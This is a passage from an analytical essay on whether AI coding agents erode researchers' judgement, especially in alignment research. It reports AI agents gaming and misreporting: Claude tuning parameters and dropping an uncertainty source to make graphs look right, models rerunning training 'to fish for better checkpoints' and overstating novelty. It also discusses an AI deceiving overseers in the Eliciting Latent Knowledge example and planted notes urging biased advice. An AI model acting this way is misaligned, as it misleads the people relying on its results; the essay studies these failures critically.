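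This is unusually direct evidence about instant implementation, but Gans changed several things at once. He worked faster, consulted fewer people and gave more of the work to AI, so isolation could have weakened the papers as much as speed did. His list also included ideas he had previously left alone, perhaps because he sensed that some weren't very good. He admits that his filter was never strong, and a colleague called him "a font for OK ideas". It is hard to know how much worse the filter became without a comparable record of his earlier papers.

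### A physics paper in two weeks

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had a better result with a single problem. In two weeks and more than 110 drafts, he used Claude Code to produce a paper that would usually have taken about a year. Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution to quantum field theory, and other physicists are using it. Anthropic, which published his account on its website, has an interest in a favourable story, but he describes the agent's mistakes in detail.

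Schwartz deliberately chose a problem whose physics he understood and that he was confident he could solve himself. It concerned a point in the distribution of debris from particle collisions where the standard approximations fail. He compares it to a project for a second-year graduate student, with an established method and a clear goal. To test what the agent could do, he gave it only written instructions and edited no files himself.

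By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the graphs match. In a later graph, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it made the error band too wide, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, on which all the later calculations depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't notice the mistake at first. He needed hours to confirm the problem, after which Claude fixed it with only a short instruction. He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run. Claude took about five minutes on each check, whereas a student who didn't know how to do it might have needed two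 weeks. Schwartz also had other AI models check the work, but he found a few places where all of them had missed the same terms.

Schwartz's expertise helped him choose a question worth answering before the agent started work, and recognise afterwards when a convincing answer was wrong. Gans used speed to work through many ideas of uncertain value, while Schwartz used it on one he had already judged carefully. The comparison suggests fast implementation does less harm when researchers screen their ideas well first, though two cases from different fields can't establish this.

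Schwartz's success also doesn't show how someone would acquire that expertise. He writes that the routine work he gave to Claude is one of the main ways graduate students learn, though he was relieved to hand it over. A student with the same agent might have accepted the first draft. In alignment research, even an expert may not know what the right answer should look like. Schwartz used Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but an expert would still need a way to detect any that remained.

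### Product teams

Product teams, like researchers, can now build things before they have thought them through. For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people in May and June 2025, including designers, engineers and product managers. All had used AI tools to turn plain-language descriptions into working software or prototypes.

They said these tools helped them try out ideas faster and let more people take part in building, but they also described relying too much on AI and "pseudo productivity". Li and colleagues identify a conflict between building a prototype efficiently and reflecting on what the product should do. In their view, people can learn from working with AI, but only if they can already code. This is similar to the difference between Schwartz and a student.

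Li and colleagues interviewed only people with hands-on experience of the tools, and recruited partly through online communities devoted to them. Their sample therefore excluded people who had avoided the tools and probably included few who had tried them and given up. The interviews show what problems users notice, but not how common these problems are or whether the products got worse.

### Six researchers in China

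In October 2026, the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily asked six researchers whether AI would weaken people's ability to do research (*有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化*, 2026). Their answers differ partly because they use AI for different things.

Ye Tao, an engineer who combines data from several sensors, worries about conceptual depth. If a camera and a motion sensor disagree about the time, Ye thinks a researcher should ask where the error comes from and whether an error of three milliseconds matters more than an error of one. Someone who asks an AI instead gets a fix without learning why it works or when it would fail. Ye thinks AI will make some researchers weaker and others stronger, depending on whether they still define the questions and decide what would count as evidence.

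Luo Tao, who studies concrete dams, sees students asking a model to suggest research topics. The suggestions look impressive but mostly rearrange existing work. In Luo's experience, good questions come from standing on a dam and wondering why a crack appeared where it did. An alignment researcher may find questions in a similar way by reading a model's strange outputs.

Chen Xiaole, who looks for useful peptides in natural products, disagreed that research ability would decline. Chen described a Chinese team that used AI to narrow 96 likely candidates to 20 before starting expensive laboratory tests. The team could then judge the AI's screening by whether the peptides showed the expected activity in those tests.

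Chen Xi, who maps connections in the brains of young zebrafish, uses AI to challenge assumptions. When the images would not line up, Chen asked a model what would follow if the errors were systematic instead of random. The answer included several possible causes, such as image distortion and gradual mechanical drift. The team still had to check each one, but the question led them to look beyond the alignment software. Using AI this way might reduce fixation, although it depended on Chen continuing to ask questions after the first answer.

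Miao Dongjing, who works on measurement, thinks people who habitually trust AI will lose their sense of where an error might be before they lose the ability to correct it. Zhang Zhengde, from the Institute of High Energy Physics, reported that some X-ray analysis now takes seconds instead of hours. Zhang argued that this makes scientists state the rules and assumptions they used to keep in their heads. If so, working with an agent could improve some planning before an experiment, because vague instructions would produce poor results.

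None of the six tested their predictions or compared students who learned with and without AI. Their disagreement is still informative because the optimistic examples mostly involve problems whose answers researchers can check, while the pessimistic ones involve choosing a question or understanding why a method works. Alignment research includes a lot of this second kind of work.

### Who writes these accounts, and when

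People are more likely to write about an experiment with AI if something memorable came of it. If Schwartz's calculation had failed after two weeks, he might have returned to his other work without telling anyone. Physicists who tried similar projects and gave up would be hard to find. Gans published an account of a failure, which makes it less likely that he was simply promoting the tools, but a striking failure is also memorable. Uneventful cases, in which an agent saved someone a few days and changed little else, probably go unreported.

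Gans's account is also open to hindsight bias, because he judged his ideas after referees had rejected or criticised some of them. A paper about airport queues may seem obviously minor once a journal has turned it down, but the same idea might have seemed charming had the journal accepted it. He believes a pause would have shown him which papers were weak, but he can't know what he would have thought. If he had rated each idea before he started, when he finished, and again before he saw the referees' reports, he could have shown when his judgement went wrong.

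Schwartz's estimate of a year has a similar weakness, because nobody did the calculation by hand for comparison. The same is true of the estimates that scientists in OpenAI's survey gave for how long their work would have taken without AI. These estimates may be roughly right, especially from people who have done similar work many times. But someone who remembers the tedious parts of the old method may forget the useful ideas they had while doing them.

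Gans has promised to report how his research goes in 2026 with the pauses and extra discussion. If his papers improve, it will be hard to tell how much these changes helped, because the AI models have improved too.

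## Judgement and conceptual work in alignment research

Schwartz could show that Claude's formula was wrong because physicists already knew how a correct one should behave. Alignment researchers have that advantage for some questions but not others.

Researchers can measure progress on sycophancy. They can ask a model questions with known answers, mention that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to it. If a new training method halves that number, and does so again on questions its developers never saw, it has probably made some progress.

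*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a problem for which researchers lack ground truth. In its example, a future AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may have internal information that the diamond has gone, while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. To train the system to tell them, they would have to reward true answers, but they can do that only when they know what happened, and in the dangerous cases they don't. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that research on misalignment also often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, with no ground truth to check the forecasts against, so researchers have to rely on judgement.

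Coding agents speed up work on sycophancy far more than work on the diamond. Whether that is good for the field depends partly on how alignment research should proceed, which is an older disagreement.

### Testing early or thinking first

In *Touch reality as soon as possible* (2023), the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan advised people in machine learning to test the main uncertainties in an idea with small experiments before building on it. Neural networks often behave unexpectedly, so a long chain of untested reasoning about them is likely to contain an error. Ethan Perez of Anthropic gave similar advice in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), where he ranks getting ideas to work quickly among the most important skills a researcher can have. In a series of posts on his research process (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes an early stage of exploration that aims to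 learn as much as possible, often before there is a precise hypothesis to test. He lists moving fast as one of his main principles, along with seeking the truth and setting priorities.

People in this tradition would see a coding agent as removing an obstacle that good researchers were already trying to get around. Suppose a team believes it has found a pattern in a model's internal activity that signals lying. An afternoon's test might show that the same pattern appears whenever the model writes fiction. Without that test, the team could spend months basing a theory of deception on a pattern that actually tracks storytelling.

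The other tradition starts with concepts. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes proposing a training method on paper, then trying to tell a specific, plausible story in which it produces a dangerous AI system. If the story holds up, he changes the method or drops it. In the diamond example, an obvious proposal is to train the system on cases that people can check and hope that it stays truthful in the others. But the system could learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. That strategy earns the same rewards in training as telling the truth, because the two answers differ only when something has fooled the camera.

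Finding this flaw did not require an experiment, and an experiment might have hidden it, because a model available today might happen to learn the truthful strategy even though a more capable one might not. Christiano looks for methods that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible story of failure is enough to reject a proposal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since before modern language models, went further. In 2018 its director, Nate Soares, called its approach "deconfusion", meaning work that lets people think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of adding eight to infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse a student today, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. MIRI thought that people were similarly confused about what it means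 for a machine to have a goal. If so, nobody can interpret the results of a benchmark that measures a model's "goals", even if an agent can run it a hundred times faster.

Both traditions have weaknesses. In 2020 MIRI announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it later turned mostly to policy and public communication. A researcher who never runs an experiment can stay wrong for a long time. On the other side, Jacob Pfau, who works on ways of overseeing advanced AI, values narrow research highly for its tight feedback loops, but warns that favouring such problems can distort a community's view of what is important. He regards this distortion as mainly a communication problem.

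Christiano's method also gives quick feedback, since a person can propose a scheme and break it in an afternoon. Before agents, this made it faster than experiments that took weeks to build, but now an experiment may take an afternoon too. Researchers could reasonably run more experiments as a result, as the models of product testing recommend, but it would be a loss if they stopped looking for the story in which a proposed scheme fails. Nobody has counted how alignment researchers divide their time between experiments and Christiano's method, before or after agents.

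### An idea tested in a day

Claude Code ran the experiment in *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty* in about a day, with two hours of human input. The experiment shows what each tradition would notice. The original idea was strategic, that an AI system that wanted to hide something could safely misbehave only if it knew nobody was testing it.

Claude Code's version used 50 tasks, such as giving investment advice or planning a marketing campaign. The planted notes recommended bad behaviour, for example biasing recommendations towards the company's own products. The warning raised detection and also reduced the share of runs in which GPT-4o followed the note from 30% to 6%. Claude never followed the note in either condition.

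Chan's advice looks good here. In two hours of work, the researcher found a sizeable effect and the surprising result that GPT-4o never questioned whether the planted note was genuine, even after a warning that its inputs might have been altered. It is hard to see how anyone would have discovered that without running the experiment.

Someone following Christiano's method would ask what else could explain the result. The models in the experiment had nothing to gain by hiding the note. The warning that some of their inputs might be there to mislead them was also a strong hint about where to look. Perhaps any instruction to watch for suspicious inputs would have worked as well, even without mentioning tests. The agent could have added that comparison in minutes if somebody had thought of it. As it stands, the experiment provides little evidence for or against the idea that inspired it.

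The write-up, which Claude Code wrote and the researcher changed only slightly, also needed closer reading. Its summary reports a larger rise in detection for GPT-4o than for Claude, but its conclusion says the effect was much larger for Claude. The conclusion is true only on a stricter measure that counts only answers identifying the note as planted, on which Claude rose from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o from 4% to 14%. The scoring needed closer checking too, since only one of the eight agents that scored the answers flagged a fault in the data that affected 68% of the runs.

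Judging fast research in general by this case would be unfair. The post is presented as a quick initial test, and the researcher deliberately did as little as possible to see what the agent could do. A careful researcher with the same agent could have spent a second day on the rival explanation.

### Quick and slow feedback

*Research Taste*, a topic page on LessWrong, describes taste as an intuition and lists both Chan's post and Christiano's among its recommended reading. Such intuitions presumably come from experience, which suggests a strong reply to the worry about instant implementation. If people learn taste by making choices and seeing how they turn out, researchers who see more outcomes should learn it faster.

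The reply is partly right, but it treats all feedback as the same. A researcher quickly learns whether the code ran, the training loss fell, or the effect appeared in a second model. It might take a year to learn whether other researchers have built on the result, whether it has failed on newer models, or whether everyone has forgotten it. Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network, and notes that a researcher gets far more data on small decisions, such as how to debug an experiment, than on large ones, such as which problem to choose. Agents greatly speed up the quick feedback, but they can't make next year's models arrive sooner or help colleagues decide sooner whether an idea was useful.

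Agents can still increase the amount of slow feedback researchers eventually get. Suppose the verdict on a project arrives a year after it ends, and an agent lets a researcher finish twelve projects a year instead of four. By the end of the second year, the researcher has verdicts on all twelve first-year projects, three times as many as before. However, the researcher chose all twelve before getting any of those verdicts. The verdicts also come from other people, who don't have three times as much time to read. Many of the projects may get no response at all, which is hard to learn from, since a paper can go unread for reasons unrelated to its quality.

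Agents can also speed up some feedback. Researchers often used to learn whether a method still worked on a larger model months later, from somebody else's paper. Now they can ask an agent to check it the same week. If a result's importance depends largely on whether it holds up under new conditions, these faster checks improve researchers' taste as well as their accuracy.

Students can learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback. A student who works on sycophancy can see a score every hour, while one who works on the diamond may go months without seeing progress. After a year, the first student will be good at finding experiments that produce clear positive results. That skill is useful, but the student and others could easily mistake it for taste. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem, to which people are also prone, in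 how AI systems select research topics. The paper calls it the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary associated with judging the Vietnam War by whatever his staff could count.

Students have traditionally avoided the wait by learning from a supervisor, who can say today that a project will probably not matter in a year. How well this works depends on the supervisor's judgement. Baig and colleagues asked ten alignment researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, the others agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

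That figure probably understates how much researchers agree in general. The same model wrote all the proposals, so many pairs may have been close in quality, and some researchers were judging work outside their speciality. In a smaller set of judgements where researchers felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague, they agreed with researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards.

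Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from weighing a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Faster experiments could settle some of the disputes about techniques, but not those about future systems or about how much weight to give importance. A student who learns taste from one supervisor is therefore partly learning that supervisor's preferences, many of which quick experiments would not test.

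No study has tracked alignment researchers' taste or the conceptual depth of their work over time, with or without agents. The scoring exercise in *TASTE* took place only once, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got better or worse. Repeating it every year with the same people, including some who use agents heavily, would be a start. It would still measure agreement with colleagues rather than whether the chosen projects turned out to matter.

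### When agents have a score to improve

If AI systems could supply good judgement themselves, it would matter less whether researchers were losing theirs. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026), in which agents worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and tried again.

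The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, it is zero if even one of them is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

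The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers who had published on these faults spent up to eight hours each developing a total of 30 ideas for seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

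The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. There were about four human ideas for each fault, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score. Even so, the researchers' judgement without feedback was often poor, though they had an average of two and a half years' experience in the field. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities. This supports Chan's advice to test early.

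Chen and colleagues then gave 30 new runs a researcher's idea as a starting point and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so human taste in choosing a method added no detectable benefit. But people had already used their judgement to choose the ten faults, inspect the benchmarks by hand and decide how to score them. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise. For problems like these, judging what to measure seems to be the part that still needs a person, and a researcher who stopped practising how to choose methods might lose little.

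Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that agents beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They argue that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. On this view, agents that take over well-specified problems would leave researchers more time for less well-specified ones.

But a score isn't always enough. Owen and Bye gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method, with a clear measure of success. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human invention on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely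 to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups overstated how novel the methods were. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still didn't match the human method.

The difference between the two studies may lie in how much invention each task needed. Anthropic's agents could raise their scores by adapting published techniques, as nearly all their methods for sycophancy did. Owen and Bye wanted an idea that was new to the models. Their agents also had a score to improve and got feedback on every run, but they didn't find a good idea. More quick feedback might not be enough for a person in the same position either.

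### Judging without a score

One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used was about alignment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had studied the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control those personas. The agent proposed hypotheses much like the human researchers' initial ones. It planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours, when the first method had produced some basic positive results, it dropped the other two.

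In both projects, agents also rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Chan's advice alone doesn't prevent this failure of early testing. A quick test can make a good idea look bad as easily as it can expose a bad one, and the person or agent running it has to judge which has happened. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had concluded no useful signal existed after trying only a few that failed.

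Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the same faults as the human experts, such as hand-picked examples. But the reviews listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike because they lacked a sense of which objections mattered. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have changed the experiment. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two projects are a small sample, though a second run of one project with a different model failed in much the same way.

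*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that three of four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper without human help failed. The problems included weak taste in designing experiments and declaring success despite obvious failures.

*TASTE* tests this kind of judgement more directly. Baig and colleagues used the researchers' scores to select 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one of the two, then asked AI models to pick the preferred proposal. The best model, Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, while other researchers would have agreed with the original preference an estimated 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance. Every other model scored within that range.

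General ability was rising quickly between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, when the tested models came out, so this sort of judgement apparently doesn't come automatically with general ability. But the labels are the opinions of a few people, and a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right.

Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed a test for. One of the models' errors was to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions said not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, although there were only 18 such pairs. A researcher who asks an agent to choose between two plans may therefore learn which plan fits the request better. If the request was a poor one, the researcher won't learn that from the agent's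 answer.

### The contrast with mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems have needed far less human judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field. About 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Both results had computer-checked proofs.

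A proof checker gives quick, final feedback. Agents can try thousands of bad ideas without misleading anyone because the checker rejects them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes early "robot scientists" that had some of the same advantage because they recorded each hypothesis and its origin in a form others could audit. Today's research agents can criticise their own work and search more widely, but neither guarantees that their claims have been independently checked.

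A checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given statement. Mathematicians had spent decades making the statement of the Navier–Stokes problem exact. Nobody has defined, in a form a computer could check, what it means for the system guarding the diamond to answer honestly, and writing that definition is the sort of task MIRI had in mind. If AI systems become able to prove almost anything people can state precisely, careful conceptual work will become more valuable, because people will need it to decide which proofs are worth having.

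Mathematics also offers a hopeful example of what can follow a fast result. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days. Because they already had a correct answer, they could concentrate on understanding it. Alignment researchers who receive a surprising result from an agent, however, must first work out whether it is true.

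### Errors that everyone shares

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one of Wen's co-authors, has written about whether AI models can learn "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, well enough to do alignment research. Pfau replies that average performance on such tasks is not the main problem. He argues that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, rather than because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If most of the field relied on one model, or a few closely related ones, the field's errors would be correlated and this protection would fail.

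If five groups check a result and each has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw, the chance that all five miss it depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If they are, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, it is 1 in 5. Real cases would fall between the two.

Pfau thinks Leike's proposed safeguards assume that people can find the fuzzy judgements and check them. But an agent writing a long piece of code makes dozens of these judgements, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, which is more than people can practically check. He also expects supervision to weaken once models work on problems beyond human ability. People know what a clear graph or a well-explained proof looks like because they have made many themselves, and they will have fewer such examples to offer for those problems. Bowkis,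 Pfau and colleagues make a related case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). As Chen and colleagues summarise it, automated research is most dangerous where flawed human judgement would let its errors go unnoticed.

This is an argument, not a measurement, and the evidence is mixed on how similar agents' work is. Anthropic's agents converged on one technique for sycophancy, but Codex varied its methods about as much as human teams did in the immigration study. The argument also implies that some of the disagreement among Baig and colleagues' researchers is useful. Their 53% agreement is a nuisance for someone building a benchmark, but the field needs independent checks, and people who expect different things of future AI systems will look for different flaws. If researchers all took their first interpretation of a result from the same agent, the field could lose that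 variety even if each person's judgement remained as good as before.

Agents might also help solve the problem. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using automated researchers for a huge amount of experimental work on how to evaluate alignment research, including ways to oversee AI systems and detect deliberate deception. For example, a team could hide errors in hundreds of research reports and measure which review methods find them. That would give reviewers quick feedback on a skill that now develops slowly. It would work best for errors that somebody already knows how to plant, which don't include mistaken concepts shared by the entire field.

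## Working practices that keep time for reflection

After his year of fast research, Gans decided to keep the AI tools but add pauses and outside opinions. Other researchers and tool designers have suggested similar practices. In the table below, "tested" means an experiment tried the practice or something close to it, though not on alignment researchers. "Advice" means the practice is supported by experience or indirect evidence.

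| Practice | Worry it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write the question, a prediction and a stopping rule before the agent starts | Less planning, fewer screens | Tested on start-up founders |
| Question the agent's plan | Less planning | Tested on writing tasks, with conflicting results |
| Work alone first when time allows | Less planning, less practice in judgement | Tested on essays, with suggestive results |
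| Have the agent build several alternatives before choosing one | Early attachment | Tested on novice designers |
| Fix a later date for comparing them | Fewer pauses, fewer screens | Tested on a building task and a route puzzle |
| Hold the result for a time before release | Fewer pauses, early attachment | Advice |
| Explain the result without the agent | Less practice in judgement | Advice |
| Ask colleagues to review it | Fewer screens | Advice |
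| Keep some days free of agents | Fewer pauses, less practice in judgement | Advice |

### Before the agent starts

A researcher can usually write down the question, the expected result and the conditions for stopping in under an hour. The best evidence that this helps comes from business. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. Some founders learned to state a theory of their problem, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. They were more likely than the others to abandon their ideas, and more likely to make one or two radical changes of strategy rather than none or more than two.

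That is roughly what people who worry about losing a screen for weak ideas would want. But some of the abandoned ideas may have been good, since a founder who gives up an idea never finds out what it would have been worth. The founders also took a whole course, so the trials can't isolate the effect of writing down a prediction.

A written prediction also makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the language model, the instructions and the handling of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. If an agent tests a safety method that does nothing in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false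 positive, the chance that at least one test looks like a success is 64%.

Vaccaro proposes preregistering the plan. Researchers can still adapt it, as long as they write the rule for adapting in advance. For example, they might agree to switch to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot.

Researchers also need to decide in advance when to stop. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several good reasons to end a line of research, including that further experiments would reveal little or that the results call for a different framing of the problem. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) fixed its hypotheses and success criteria before paying for any runs, and committed to not stopping early just because a result looked significant. One of its 15 planned runs kept failing, so before the fifth attempt the team wrote down that it would not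 try again if that one failed. It did fail, and the team recorded the result as missing.

Working without AI first takes longer than writing a page. In the essay experiment, starting without the chatbot tended to help people who had 30 minutes, but not those who had 10. An alignment researcher might read a model's outputs before asking an agent to summarise them. Working this way is a poor use of the last days before a deadline.

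### Questioning the agent's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before or alongside their work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts could make people examine such plans more critically, in an online experiment with 214 people and interviews with 12 others. The online participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any prompt they were assigned, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

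- The assumptions prompt (45 people) asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of the plan. This group changed its ratings most often, gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest faulty drafts.
- The what-if prompt (50 people) asked which step was most critical and what would happen if it changed or failed. This group gave the least accurate feedback and accepted the most faulty drafts.
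- People who got both prompts (59 people) came second on accuracy. They rated the prompts as more helpful than the other groups did, but also as more mentally demanding than the assumptions group did.
- People with no prompt (60 people) changed their ratings least often and came third on accuracy.

The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the what-if group (p = 0.008). It also accepted fewer than the group with no prompt, but that difference could be chance. The only clear difference from the no-prompt group was that the assumptions group changed their ratings more often, and those changes were not necessarily corrections.

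In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that the group with no prompt had (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), even though its raw scores were higher. The analysis also reversed the difference between tasks, with higher accuracy on those that contained errors, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome backwards. If so, the assumptions prompt worked better than their main comparisons suggest, but otherwise it may have done harm.

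The interviews give some evidence that the prompts changed how people worked. Participants who had ignored the plan went back to it, and often to the source documents too. Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions prompt, four the what-if prompt and one no prompt at all. In the online experiment, overall mental workload did not differ clearly between the groups, so asking what a plan assumes seems easy enough to try. However, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions that participants chose from, although they could also add their own. A researcher who asks an agent to list its assumptions may likewise get only the ones the agent can identify.

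### Several versions, and a date for comparing them

When an agent can build five versions of an experiment overnight, a researcher can put off choosing between them. Novice designers made better advertisements when they worked on several before getting any feedback, and people in the coin experiment tended to earn more when someone else set the time for committing to a design. The main drawback is the attention it takes to read all five versions, which may turn out to be nearly the same.

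Teams also have to decide how often to look at each other's work. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person made 17 attempts at the same map. Some could see their partners' latest routes in every round, some in every third round, and some never.

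| Partners' routes visible | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, and their average routes were just as good. Compared with groups that had no contact, they had better average routes and found the shortest route more often, though the second difference could be chance. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most after a period apart followed by seeing the others' worse routes.

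In further trials, when people could reload their own best route with one click, they tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and groups with occasional contact found the shortest route only 39.3% of the time. A coding agent offers a similar shortcut, because it often extends existing code. Asking it for at least one version that starts from an empty folder might bring back some variety.

Three researchers in a laboratory could work on a question separately, each with an agent, and compare results every Thursday instead of sharing everything as it arrives. The benefit that Bernstein and colleagues found from intermittent sharing may not carry over to research, because people in their experiment saw the exact length of every route and knew at once which was better. They also do not expect the same benefit on simple problems, or on problems where similar solutions can differ greatly in quality.

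### Between the result and its release

A holding period is a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, between finishing a result and releasing it. Diaries kept by physicists and writers give the practice some indirect support, since ideas that had come with a feeling of sudden insight seemed much less important months later. During the holding period, someone else may publish first. If the result is evidence of a dangerous fault in a system that people are already using, withholding it would be wrong, and the researcher should at least tell the developer immediately.

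The researcher can use part of that time to explain the result on a blank page, with the agent closed. In the web game experiment, students who had used an agent were worse at saying what their code was for, and an unaided explanation would expose that sort of gap. The explanation should include a prediction about a case that nobody has tried, because people can fluently explain something they have misunderstood. This might take a morning, or longer if the explanation fails.

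Colleagues can object to things the researcher has stopped noticing, though consulting them takes up their time. *The human experience of coding with an agent*, a post from the American cancer research centre Fred Hutch, recommends discussing ideas with other people and starting a new agent to criticise those ideas. It advises taking an agent's objections seriously but giving its praise much less weight. Colleagues will be more useful if they interpret the results before they hear the researcher's account or consult the same agent.

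Days without agents protect the habit of working things out. In *Read Less, Steer More*, the programmer ezyang suggests a milder practice, in which beginners spend some time approving every edit an agent makes. People who think by typing code should keep typing it, at least at first. ezyang thinks modern agents generally work better when they can edit freely, so the slower mode is for training. An experienced researcher might instead spend a day reading transcripts or looking for flaws in an argument on paper, but would lose a day of experiments unless agents ran in the background.

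Before release, a team could also use the PROOF Ladder, a scale that Barnes proposed in November 2026 for numerical work done with AI. PROOF stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability.

1. Self-consistent: the team keeps its code and data under version control, and its tests cover nearly all the code.
2. Published: the team releases the data and explains how it used AI.
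3. Reproducible: the team publishes instructions for regenerating the results and has followed them successfully.
4. Traceable: other people can follow every result back to the raw data and read the full record of prompts.
5. Regenerated: the researcher gets acceptably close results by building the analysis again with a different agent.
6. Attested: independent researchers publicly confirm that they have done so too, with several agents.

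Nobody has tested whether the ladder improves research, and Barnes leaves open whether climbing it would take less effort than working without AI. The ladder could expose an agent's unannounced change to a data file. It would do little to fix a badly framed question, and Barnes notes that even the top level does not mean a result is true. For example, a lie detector that responds to wording instead of lies could reach level six. The ladder may still encourage some reflection, because level four requires planning from the start and a log of what the researcher did without AI.

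### Friction built into the tools

All of these practices depend on willpower, which may not last. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) describes software engineers who became less mentally engaged with a task as they worked with a coding agent. Some designers therefore want the tools themselves to slow people down at chosen moments, an approach they call "productive friction".

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, examined six tools that build websites from plain-language requests. They argue that fast, polished results encourage people to accept the first plausible design, and they propose interruptions at three levels:

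- For an individual who asks for a website for a café in São Paulo, the tool would show contrasting visual styles and ask which one fits before writing any code.
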